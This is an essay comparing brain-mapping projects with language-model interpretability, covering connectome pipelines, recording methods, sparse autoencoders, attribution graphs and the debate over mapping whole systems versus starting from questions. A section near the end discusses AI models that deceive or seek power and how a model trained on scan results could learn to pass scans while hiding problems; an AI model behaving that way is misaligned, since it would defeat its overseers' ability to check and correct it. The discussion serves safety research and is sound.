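# Large-scale brain mapping projects and their lessons for scaling interpretability

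## What brain maps and model maps record

Large-scale brain mapping is the attempt to record the cells of a nervous system, and the connections between them, across a whole brain or a large part of one. Neuroscientists have pursued it since the 1980s, when a group in Cambridge finished tracing the wiring of a millimetre-long worm by hand. Public funders have since paid for much larger efforts on flies, mice and people. AI researchers now attempt something similar with language models. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Some of them now catalogue millions of these parts. Brain mapping began about four decades earlier, so it is the obvious place to learn what such a large catalogue is useful for. But the two kinds of map do not record quite the same things, so a lesson from brain mapping applies to language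 models only if it holds despite those differences.

### Neurons, synapses and cell types

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It receives input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along another fibre called the axon. The output consists of spikes, which are voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond each. Where an axon meets another neuron, it can form a contact called a synapse. There the first cell releases a chemical that makes the second more or less likely to spike. Many neurons have synapses with thousands of others, and *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) puts the number of synapses in the human brain in the trillions.

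Nobody can reason about a hundred thousand neurons one at a time, so anatomists sort them into cell types, groups that share a shape, a pattern of gene expression, a set of connections or a kind of activity. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that this reduces about 10,000 neurons to a few hundred types in the fruit fly's optic lobe, where the same columns of cells repeat across the visual field. How finely to divide the neurons depends on the purpose. A theorist may need only two types, excitatory and inhibitory, while an experimenter wants groups small enough to switch on and off with genetic tools. The MICrONS Consortium, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, publishes several classifications of the same cells and calls the definition of a cell type "an active area of research".

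A connectome is a map of every neuron in a piece of nervous system and the synapses that join them. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reserve the word for a map of an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain, by analogy with the genome. The MICrONS team also uses it for a map of a block that makes up far less than 1 percent of a mouse brain. This looser usage does little harm if readers remember that many of the axons in a block come from cells outside it, which the map cannot identify.

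### How a connectome is made

Skilled researchers took about a decade to produce the worm's first connectome, tracing its cells in felt-tip pen on printed micrographs. Machines now do most of the work, but the order of the steps has changed little. The MICrONS block is a good example of the process, and *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

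1. Fix and slice. Technicians harden the tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up dark, set it in resin and cut it. The slices have to be very thin, or a fibre blurs into the ones above and below it. The MICrONS team cut 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the blade in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because the loss of several sections in a row would break every fibre that crossed the gap.
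2. Image. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the finest fibres, so the team used electron microscopes. Five automated instruments ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images, which software then stitched together and aligned.
3. Trace. An image-recognition network predicts where the boundaries between cells lie, and a further program joins the enclosed patches, slice by slice, into three-dimensional cells. Dendrites come out well. Thin axons often break off early or fuse with a neighbour.
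4. Detect synapses. Another network marks each synapse and assigns it a sending and a receiving cell. It found 524 million. Against 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand, its precision was 96 percent (the share of its detections that were real) and its recall 89 percent (the share of real synapses that it found), so it missed roughly one in nine.
5. Proofread. People, and increasingly software, split cells that the tracing has wrongly fused and rejoin the ones it has broken.

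Proofreading, the last step, limits how fast a brain can be mapped. By September 2024 the MICrONS block had received more than a million edits, but only 1,433 of its roughly 84,000 separately traced neurons had proofread axons. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that the fly brain took three million edits at an average of 79 seconds each, or 33 person-years. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) reports that 29 expert proofreaders spent about 44 person-years over three years on a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) calls proofreading the dominant cost in the pipeline.

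Counts of cells and synapses are a poor measure of how good a map is. Even in the finished map of the fly brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach 93.7 percent of the sending sides of synapses to a proofread neuron but only 44.7 percent of the receiving sides. Most receiving sides are on tiny twigs that the tracing leaves unconnected to their neurons. They count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, so the map omits weak connections but keeps nearly all the strong ones.

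Even careful proofreading leaves some things missing from a brain map. The fly images are too coarse to show electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells. Electron microscopy alone also reveals little about which receptors a cell has or about neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin. Jain and Lichtman point out that these neuromodulators can reconfigure a whole circuit without visibly changing its wiring. The number of synapses between two cells is only a rough guide to how strongly one drives the other. The map also shows only one animal at one moment, because the tissue is dead.

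### Recording what neurons do

A functional recording measures what neurons do over time. Large projects rely on two methods, and they distort the picture in different ways.

Calcium imaging detects the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers breed mice whose neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, then film the glow through a microscope. Bae and colleagues recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons this way while one mouse watched film clips. The recording shows where each cell sits, so they could look for the same cells in the electron microscope images, using cell bodies and blood vessels as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Calcium is a slow and indirect measure of spikes. Most studies capture between 1 and 30 frames a second, and the method rarely reaches deeper than a millimetre unless surgeons remove the tissue above.

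Neuropixels probes measure voltage directly. A probe is a silicon needle; the type used in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) has a shank 10 millimetres long and 70 micrometres wide with 960 recording sites, of which about 380 can record at once, 30,000 times a second. It reaches deep structures and times spikes to less than a millisecond. But every site picks up many cells at once, so software has to work out which spike came from which cell by the shape of the pulse and its spread across neighbouring sites, a step called spike sorting. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* that the field still lacks rigorous validation of the many algorithms in use. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), from the International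 Brain Laboratory consortium, each probe yielded an average of 889 candidate units, of which 108 passed as well-isolated single neurons. Those that pass are also a biased sample, because electrodes favour large cells that fire often, according to *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (2020).

Two careful laboratories could report different basic facts about the same patch of cortex because they used different recording methods. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared 41,578 neurons recorded by calcium imaging with 11,030 recorded by Neuropixels electrodes, all from the visual cortex of mice that saw the same pictures in near-identical rigs. Both methods gave similar results for which stimuli neurons prefer, but more neurons responded in the electrode recordings,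 and neurons appeared more selective in the imaging data. Siegle and colleagues attribute these differences to the calcium signal exaggerating bursts of spikes and losing isolated ones, and to spike sorting missing quiet cells or merging them. Converting the spikes into simulated calcium signals narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Inside a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last produces a prediction of the next word or word fragment. Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each value influences later ones. The activations are the temporary values it computes for a particular input. Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while it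 runs (Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, 2022).

An artificial neuron is one hidden unit in a layer, with an activation computed from its inputs. In a language model, the neurons are in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate with attention components that move information between positions in the text. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron's whole effect is to add a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running internal state. An artificial neuron has no spikes, branches or chemistry, and it only loosely resembles a living neuron.

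These activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things; Anthropic (2023) cites one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. On this view, the natural unit is the feature, a direction in the model's internal activity (a particular combination of many neurons) that researchers take to stand for one concept. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is hard to find. Defining a feature as something a person can articulate excludes any that people do not understand, and defining it as an "independent unit" of the representation is vague.

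The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activity by combining a few features from a long list. This list is called the feature dictionary, and researchers name each entry by looking at the passages of text that activate it most. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the activity it misses stays unexplained.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

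A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others while a model produced one particular output. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to imitate the model's MLPs, and put it in their place. On the small 18-layer model they studied most closely, the substitute gave the same next word as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For the single prompt under study, they then add back the remaining error and hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly.

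With attention held fixed, the influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is a simple product:

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the source feature's activity, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the effective weight from *s* to *t*. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. A short prompt can produce millions of these links, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold, leaving hundreds, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

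One example from Ameisen and colleagues is a prompt that introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket with the letter N. The model completes the acronym with DAG. The graph shows a path from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path runs through features for saying that word's first letter, and the three paths meet at the output. To test the graph, the researchers push a feature up or down and check how later features change. The changes mostly match the graph's predictions. The graph doesn't show why attention moved information where it did, and a graph for one prompt may not hold for another.

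In 2026 several groups reopened the question of whether features are needed at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and traced circuits on them directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons of the early image model InceptionV1. The basic unit of a model map is about as unsettled as the cell type is in neuroscience.

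### The two kinds of map compared

A language model's weights are its closest match to a connectome, and its developers have all of them before any interpretability research begins. *Interpreting biological vs. artificial neural networks*, a note from a fly connectomics researcher, points out that this wiring is all there is to an artificial network, whereas brains also signal outside their synapses. Mapping a model mostly means choosing units, naming them and finding the circuits, which is the work that comes after a connectome in brain mapping.

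| | Brain map | Model map |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron, or cell type | Artificial neuron, or learned feature |
| Connection | Synapses, with their number as a rough guide to strength | Weights; in an attribution graph, the influence of one feature on another for one output |
| Activity | Calcium glow or spikes, from a sample of cells | Exact activations of every unit, for any input |
| Intervention | Silencing or stimulating chosen cells in a living animal | Changing a neuron or feature and running the input again |
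| Missing | Neuromodulators, most electrical synapses, true synaptic strengths, change over time | Causes of attention patterns, activity that the features fail to reproduce, an agreed unit |

The main projects, by date:

- 1986: John White and colleagues publish the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, about 300 neurons.
- 2011–2021: Several groups trace the wiring behind motion detection in the mouse retina and the fly's internal compass.
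- 2013: The European Union launches the Human Brain Project, and the United States announces the BRAIN Initiative.
- 2023: Anthropic uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model.
- 2024: The FlyWire consortium publishes the brain of an adult female fly, 139,255 neurons.
- 2025: MICrONS releases activity and wiring from one mouse, and the International Brain Laboratory its brain-wide recordings.
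- 2025: Anthropic publishes attribution graphs for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- November 2026: The company Goodfire publishes an atlas of a language model's neurons with Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.
- December 2026: Anthropic's team reports a turn from full decomposition of models towards present-day safety work, in a post by Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

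Some people conclude from the brain projects that researchers should collect a comprehensive dataset before deciding which questions it should answer. Others conclude that researchers should first choose a behaviour, a hypothesis or a practical problem, and map only what is relevant to it. A third group doubts that the difficulties of mapping brains apply to artificial networks, which they expect to be much easier to map.

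## The case for mapping the whole system first

In *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), Abbott, Bock and colleagues proposed mapping every synapse in a mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million neurons. They expected the project to produce about a million terabytes of data and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They saw it as a strength that the map was not meant to answer any single question. Large projects in genomics and astronomy matter, they argued, because people keep bringing new questions to the same data. The 25 signatories included Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, Viren Jain of Google and Sebastian Seung of Princeton. All three have spent years building connectomes, so they know the work well and also stand to gain from a complete map.

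### Finding what nobody was looking for

The stain Camillo Golgi discovered in 1873 colours a few neurons at random and leaves their neighbours invisible, so the shape of each stained cell stands out. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to draw the brain's pathways. But Jain and Lichtman point out that he drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A dense map includes every cell in a block of tissue, whether or not it fits a theory.

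Experiments on behaviour have a similar bias. Ian Meinertzhagen, who helped to map the fly brain, wrote in *Of what use is connectomics?* (2018) that in such work "one only finds what one seeks", and that most investigators start from something an animal will do in a laboratory. His example is Dm8, a cell type in the fly's visual system that nobody had paid much attention to. An early wiring map showed that its main input came from light receptors tuned to ultraviolet, which suggested that Dm8 was involved in ultraviolet vision. This led other researchers to silence its output and test how flies move towards ultraviolet light, and the prediction held.

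The mappers noticed Dm8 early only because its branches are thick and easy to trace, so larger maps provide better examples. Abbott and colleagues report that about half of the over 25,000 neurons reconstructed in the fly's central brain were new to science, even though biologists had catalogued fly cell types with genetic tools and light microscopes. Meinertzhagen reports that many of the wiring patterns in part of the mushroom body, a centre for learning, came as a complete surprise, although biologists had studied it for more than 30 years.

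In an interview for Knowable Magazine's *Mapping the brain to understand the mind* (2022), Lichtman concluded from results like these that most ideas about the brain are wrong for lack of data, and that data supply "things that your imagination wasn't big enough to have thought of".

It is less clear how many of the unexpected connections matter. Meinertzhagen infers from the number of unexplained connections that flies must have many behaviours nobody has looked for yet. But he also suggests that the weaker connections may be silent, left over from an ancestor, or the result of small errors as the brain grew. A dense map gives researchers a long list of candidates that they still have to test one by one.

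### Showing that a connection is absent

Theories of neural circuits usually assume some rule about which neurons connect. Seung (2009), in *Reading the Book of Memory*, writes the general form as

Pr[*C*(*i*,*j*) = 1] = *F*(*l*(*i*), *l*(*j*))

*C*(*i*,*j*) is 1 if neuron *j* connects to neuron *i*. The label *l* can be any property of a cell apart from its wiring, such as its type or the angle of line it responds to best. *F* gives the probability of a connection for each pair of labels. Some models of visual cortex assume that excitatory neurons connect if they prefer similar angles. Seung thinks the chance to refute such rules may matter more than the chance to confirm them.

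Refuting a rule often means showing that connections it predicts are absent, which is hard to do from a sample. Light microscopes can show that two cells touch, but cells can touch without forming a synapse. Better methods can identify connected pairs, and testing enough pairs gives a good estimate of how common a connection is, but it can't easily show that the connection never occurs. If a researcher tests 300 pairs and finds no connection, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence), so a cell with thousands of possible partners could still have dozens of connections. A dense map covers every pair in the block of tissue. It also shows which cells an axon passes without forming a synapse, so researchers can tell whether a connection is missing because the axon avoided the cell or because it never came near it.

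Dense maps also make errors easier to catch. Every fibre has to belong to some cell, so a mistake in tracing one neuron tends to leave an unattached fragment elsewhere in the map.

Mapping software can still miss synapses. The MICrONS software missed about one in nine. If the misses were independent, it would overlook a single-synapse connection 11 percent of the time, but would miss all five synapses of a stronger connection less than twice in 100,000. In practice the misses cluster, because a break in a traced axon removes every synapse beyond it. So when a connectome shows no connection between two cells, that is good evidence only that they have no strong chemical connection, and only if both cells were carefully proofread. This is still stronger evidence of absence than a sample can provide.

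### One map, many questions

The worm connectome is the best evidence that a map can help people its makers didn't have in mind. Sydney Brenner, who started the project, wanted to know whether altered wiring explained the odd behaviour of mutant worms. Other biologists used the map to work out how a worm backs away from a touch on the head. As Seung describes it, they identified the motor neurons attached to the swimming muscles, found candidate touch receptors through a genetic screen, and searched the wiring for cells that linked the two. Then they destroyed cells with a laser to see which ones the worm needed for this response. Later groups took the same approach to feeding and navigation.

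Brenner would not have predicted all of this. *The beginning of connectomics*, a commentary on the original 1986 paper, recounts that when a colleague proposed to study learning and memory, Brenner replied that he did not think worms learned or remembered anything, though in fact they do. According to the same commentary, the map took so long to become useful because biologists first had to fill enormous gaps in what they knew about genes and cells. The argument for reuse is sound, but the benefits took decades to arrive, and no language model is likely to stay in service that long.

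### Where the genome analogy breaks

Advocates of connectomes nearly always compare them to the human genome. Two geneticists take up the comparison sympathetically in *What connectomics can learn from genomics* (Chen and Flint, 2021). They recall that critics called genome-wide surveys "fishing trips", but sequencing the genome made it routine for a single laboratory to find the mutation behind a disease, which could previously win a scientist a chair at a leading university.

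But a genome is much easier to read than a connectome. A gene is a string of letters, and cells translate it into protein by a code that is almost the same in every tissue and every species. A biologist who finds a new gene can usually work out which protein it makes without knowing anything about the cell it came from. (It is harder to work out when a cell uses the gene, and the sequence alone was not enough for that.) Synapses have no such code. Their effect depends on what else is active, and on receptors and neuromodulators that a wiring map leaves out. In flies, the neuromodulator octopamine changes which speeds of motion certain visual neurons respond to best, without changing their wiring. *In Silico*, a discussion of large-scale brain models, warns that models based on connectivity without such information may be "severely limited". Meinertzhagen considers a connectome necessary for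 explaining behaviour but doesn't know anyone who considers it sufficient.

The analogy also assumes that one reference copy can represent every individual. Chen and Flint note that some inbred strains of mice have nearly twice as many of certain retinal cells as others, yet all of them can see. They treat the worm as the exception, with identical connections in every animal, but Abbott and colleagues cite substantial differences even between genetically identical worms. The first mouse connectome's proposers describe it as a baseline for comparison, so much of its value would depend on having a second and a third to compare it with.

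Chen and Flint's strongest evidence against mapping the whole system first is a comprehensive survey of the fly brain that tested behaviour rather than mapping neurons. Researchers manipulated more than two thousand groups of neurons, one group at a time, and ran almost half a million flies through automated behaviour tests. They found regions involved in courtship, aggression and sleep, but no new mechanism. Maps of the fly's motion detectors and internal compass did reveal mechanisms, and the people who studied those maps already had a question in mind. Chen and Flint conclude that researchers don't need to finish mapping the whole brain before asking a specific question.

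### Tools that outlast the project

Defenders of the first map argue that the tools built to make it will remain even if the map disappoints. Lichtman describes connectomics as a chain of perhaps 20 steps, from preserving the tissue to checking the result. If each step works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about one time in eight. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about four times in five. Hardly anyone would do the engineering needed for that improvement for a single small experiment, but a brain-scale project requires it.

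Good evidence supports this argument. The first worm connectome took a decade, and by 2021 a team had completed eight in two years, which Jain and Lichtman count as a forty-fold speedup. The Human Genome Project faced similar doubts about its cost and purpose, but *A Student's Guide to Neural Circuit Tracing* credits it with dramatic advances in sequencing. Abbott and colleagues also expect later mouse connectomes to be "vastly less expensive" than the first.

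Chen and Flint doubt that the benefit will spread as widely. Sequencing machines ended up in ordinary laboratories. A fly researcher can look up the published wiring for free, but may well need the wiring of a mutant for the next experiment, and only a few specialised centres can produce it. The argument also proves less than data-first advocates want, because it justifies building better tools, and those tools would work just as well for making a small map to answer one question.

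### What counts as understanding

Jain and Lichtman call the lack of bias in a dense map "a blessing and a curse". A map of everything is accurate but very hard to follow, unlike Cajal's selective drawings. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, a reply to the mouse proposal, complains that the proposal's signatories seemed to see no need for conceptual work. The complaint is a little unfair, since they wrote that making sense of the map would take new theory. But they expected most of that difficulty to come after the map was finished, and a critic could reasonably want some of the theory first.

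Lichtman has responded by questioning what "understanding" means. He told Nautilus in 2020 that nobody claims to understand New York City, and that the reason is how much happens there at once rather than a shortage of data. Language can express only one idea at a time, so he proposed that neuroscientists aim to describe the brain and let hypotheses come from the description.

By 2026 he and Jain had a more demanding proposal. Jain and Lichtman suggest three benchmarks for whether someone understands a neural circuit:

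1. Simulation. Given the wiring and the relevant physiology, a model reproduces the activity that the circuit would show for a wide range of inputs.
2. Perturbation. The model predicts what changes if an experimenter silences particular neurons, cuts connections or alters the strength of synapses.
3. Generation. A model trained on real connectomes produces new ones that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from them.

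None of the three requires an explanation simple enough for a person to hold in mind. Jain and Lichtman think evolution has left brains with so many ad hoc fixes that a simple explanation will be hard to find, though they don't quite say that we can do without one.

Perturbation is the most convincing of the benchmarks. Many combinations of synaptic strengths can reproduce the same recordings, so a model can match the activity for the wrong reasons, and removing a cell is a good way to detect this. Generation is the weakest, at least in its statistical form, because a program could produce lifelike wiring without capturing anything about what the wiring computes.

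One objection is that a working copy of a brain would be as opaque as the brain itself. Lichtman conceded this to Nautilus, saying that a network with the wiring of a human brain would be as mysterious to people as deep learning already is. But the copy would be far more useful to experimenters than an opaque brain, because they could record from every unit, silence any combination of cells, and run thousands of trials before choosing the few worth repeating in an animal. Someone looking for a treatment for schizophrenia might also accept reliable predictions without an explanation.

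That is a good reply for neuroscience, but it doesn't carry over to language models, because their developers already have the copy. They can run the model on any input, delete any neuron and observe the effect, and train a similar network whenever they can pay for the computing. If the three benchmarks are taken literally, developers have understood their models since training ended, but they plainly haven't. They still lack a way to predict how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried, and for that they need a description shorter than the model.

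### The same ambition in AI

Interpretability has an equally confident version of the data-first view. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive, seek power or give way to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). He compared it to an MRI that a doctor uses to diagnose a disease and repeats to check whether treatment is working. He bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, but he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 because he expected that extremely capable AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027.

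Amodei credits Chris Olah as unusual for seriously trying to understand everything that neural networks do. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the same goal, "to fully understand how neural networks work", against researchers who have moved to more practical projects. Eric Ho, whose company Goodfire builds interpretability tools, predicted in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028. Anthropic's team has since turned away from complete decomposition, and Amodei's deadline is close.

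Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the map covered at most about 3 percent of Sonnet's features.

In most of biology, a map of 3 percent of a system can be useful. What a researcher learns from a few fly circuits remains true even if the other circuits are unmapped. A safety check needs wider coverage because its purpose is to rule something out. If a model has a mechanism for deceiving its users in the unmapped 97 percent, the check will miss it and the developer will release the model. The chance of missing such a mechanism may be even higher than 97 percent. Sparse autoencoders learn to reproduce a model's typical activity, so they are less likely to learn features for mechanisms that operate only in rare circumstances, which are the ones safety teams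 most want to find.

Testing a model's behaviour does not fill the gap. Amodei compares asking a model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also warns developers not to train a model on the results of its scans. If they reward clean scans, training may teach the model to produce them even when it has a problem, and the scan would then no longer be an independent check. Brain mappers have not faced this problem, because the brains they study are not trained on the results of the mapping.

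So completeness matters more for AI safety than for neuroscience, but it is hard to know when a map is complete. Enumerative safety is a proposal to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that it is "very poorly specified" and that similar attempts on vision models did not quite work. A connectome has a natural end because a brain has a fixed number of cells, but a feature dictionary can always be longer, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it includes every important feature. Several groups argued in 2026 that artificial neurons are good enough units. If they are right, this particular problem goes away, because the developer knows exactly how many neurons a model has.

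A complete list of a model's features would still leave most of the work to do. A harmful plan could combine only ordinary features, such as those for dates, passwords and politeness, in an unusual way. Amodei raises this difficulty himself. He imagines that researchers know all of a model's concepts and circuits, and asks, "So what?" To find deception, they would first need some idea of what it looks like in those concepts and circuits.

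## The case for starting from a question

Critics of large brain-mapping projects doubt that a longer list of parts would help neuroscience either, and would rather start from a question. Their several reasons are separate, so a reader can accept some without the others.

### Which details matter

In *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience* (2017), the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac described instruments that produce data at an exponentially growing rate, and international projects that aim to simulate a whole human brain within decades. He saw no matching progress in theory. He thought each technical advance reveals previously unknown variables and mechanisms, so the problem grows along with the data. In *“Big Data” and Industrialisation of Neurosciences* (2018), he warned of a "techno-science" bubble and urged neuroscientists to identify what was holding them back before they industrialised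 anything.

*Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience* traces the complaint that neuroscience lacks theory to the early 1990s, when Churchland and Sejnowski called the field "data rich, but theory poor". The large projects came later, so they can't have caused the shortage of theory, but by Frégnac's account two more decades of data did not end it.

A system that somebody already understands makes it easier to see why data might not be enough. Lazebnik (2002) looked for such a system after deciding that biologists in his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves, understood less with every new fact. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, he chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts and imagined biologists trying to repair it.

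The biologists would buy a supply of identical working radios, open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. Someone would find that the music stops without a certain long metal object and name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would show that some radios play well without it and need a piece of graphite instead. Eventually the biologists would have a list of every part, every connection, and the effect of removing each part.

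The list would let the biologists replace a part that had visibly burnt out, but it would be little use if several parts were out of tune, because a part's appearance and connections don't show its setting. An engineer would do better, because a circuit diagram gives each capacitor's capacitance and leaves out its colour. Biologists without a theory of circuits have no reason to measure capacitance rather than colour.

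Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use. This advice is about how to describe a system, so people who want to map everything first could follow it too.

### Neuroscience on a video game chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned the radio story into an experiment. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors using software and handwork. That work produced a complete wiring diagram and a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

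Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off, and carries it out. To add two numbers, for example, it takes them from small stores called registers, passes them through an arithmetic unit and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this description.

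They had earlier written a program that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and had tried it on the wiring around three of the chip's registers. It picked out transistors that hold a value between clock ticks, others that mostly invert signals, and others that link the registers to a shared data line. These groups are sensible, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show what the circuit computes.

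**Lesions.** They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. About 45 percent of the transistors made no difference, and almost as many stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. Each of those 186 does some small generic job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while it was starting, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

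To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as neurons in visual cortex respond to particular angles. But none of the five transistors they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the apparent tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

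**Dimensionality reduction.** This method describes the activity of thousands of units as a mixture of a few shared patterns. If *X* is the table of every transistor's activity over time, the program looks for two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, with no negative entries, that make

‖*WH* − *X*‖²

as small as possible. *W* holds each transistor's share in each pattern, and *H* the strength of each pattern over time. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals matter to the chip, but someone who had found them would still be a long way from the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

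Other methods did no better. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. Another method tested whether one region's past activity predicts another's future activity. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip stores running results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

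Jonas and Kording blame several things for these failures. A whole game uses so much of the chip at once that removing a part reveals little about what that part does. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeatedly computed one sum. The pattern-finding method could find only linear mixtures and could not represent parts made of smaller parts. Jonas and Kording also never searched for an adder, which they could have done if they had started with the idea that processors contain adders.

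### How much the chip proves

The experiment is good evidence that perfect data and standard analyses can leave people without an explanation. It is weaker evidence for starting from a question, because nobody tried that on the chip. Jonas and Kording also ran each analysis more or less once, whereas a working laboratory would use one result to design the next experiment. And because they already knew how the chip works, they had to judge how much someone else would have learned. A fairer test would be to give the simulation to people who had never seen a diagram of a processor and let them experiment for a year.

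The chip's wiring diagram also succeeded by another standard. Jonas and Kording call it the "first crucial step" towards the simulation. The diagram, combined with the known behaviour of a transistor, reproduces the chip's activity and predicts the effect of any lesion, which satisfies two of the three benchmarks that Jain and Lichtman propose for understanding a neural circuit. By those benchmarks, the chip was understood before the neuroscientific analysis began.

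A more common objection is that a small team designed the chip, while brains and language models learn. Massive Science compares learning to climbing a mountain by always walking uphill, instead of parachuting onto the peak. In one way this difference makes the chip's results more worrying, because methods that fail on the chip ought to struggle with something messier. Engineers like tidy, separate modules, and the chip has only one kind of component, no randomness and no limits on how experimenters can manipulate it.

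But the chip is a poor substitute for a brain in the lesion and tuning-curve tests, because it is a general-purpose machine. *Donkey Kong* is a program stored outside the processor, and the same transistors could run a spreadsheet, so a search for transistors devoted to *Donkey Kong* could not have succeeded. A brain stores much of what it has learned in its connections, and a language model stores what it has learned in its weights, so their parts can be specialised in ways that a processor's transistors can't. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing a single neuron from a worm, or the H1 neuron from a fly, can markedly change behaviour. The connectivity and dimensionality results carry over better, because those methods were used to look for the chip's own organisation, which does exist.

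Better analyses might also succeed where these failed. Jonas and Kording agree, and they recommend testing new methods on the chip before anyone relies on them for brains. If so, the problem lies with current software, and data-first advocates can reasonably hope to fix it. This leaves the critics with a narrower point that still seems logically correct to me, which is that software needs some idea of what would count as a part in order to search for parts within parts.

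### Behaviour before mechanism

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues think the chip study went wrong before the analysis started, because ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing barely counts as behaviour. They argue that researchers should work out what an animal is doing, and by what rules, before they look for the neurons responsible.

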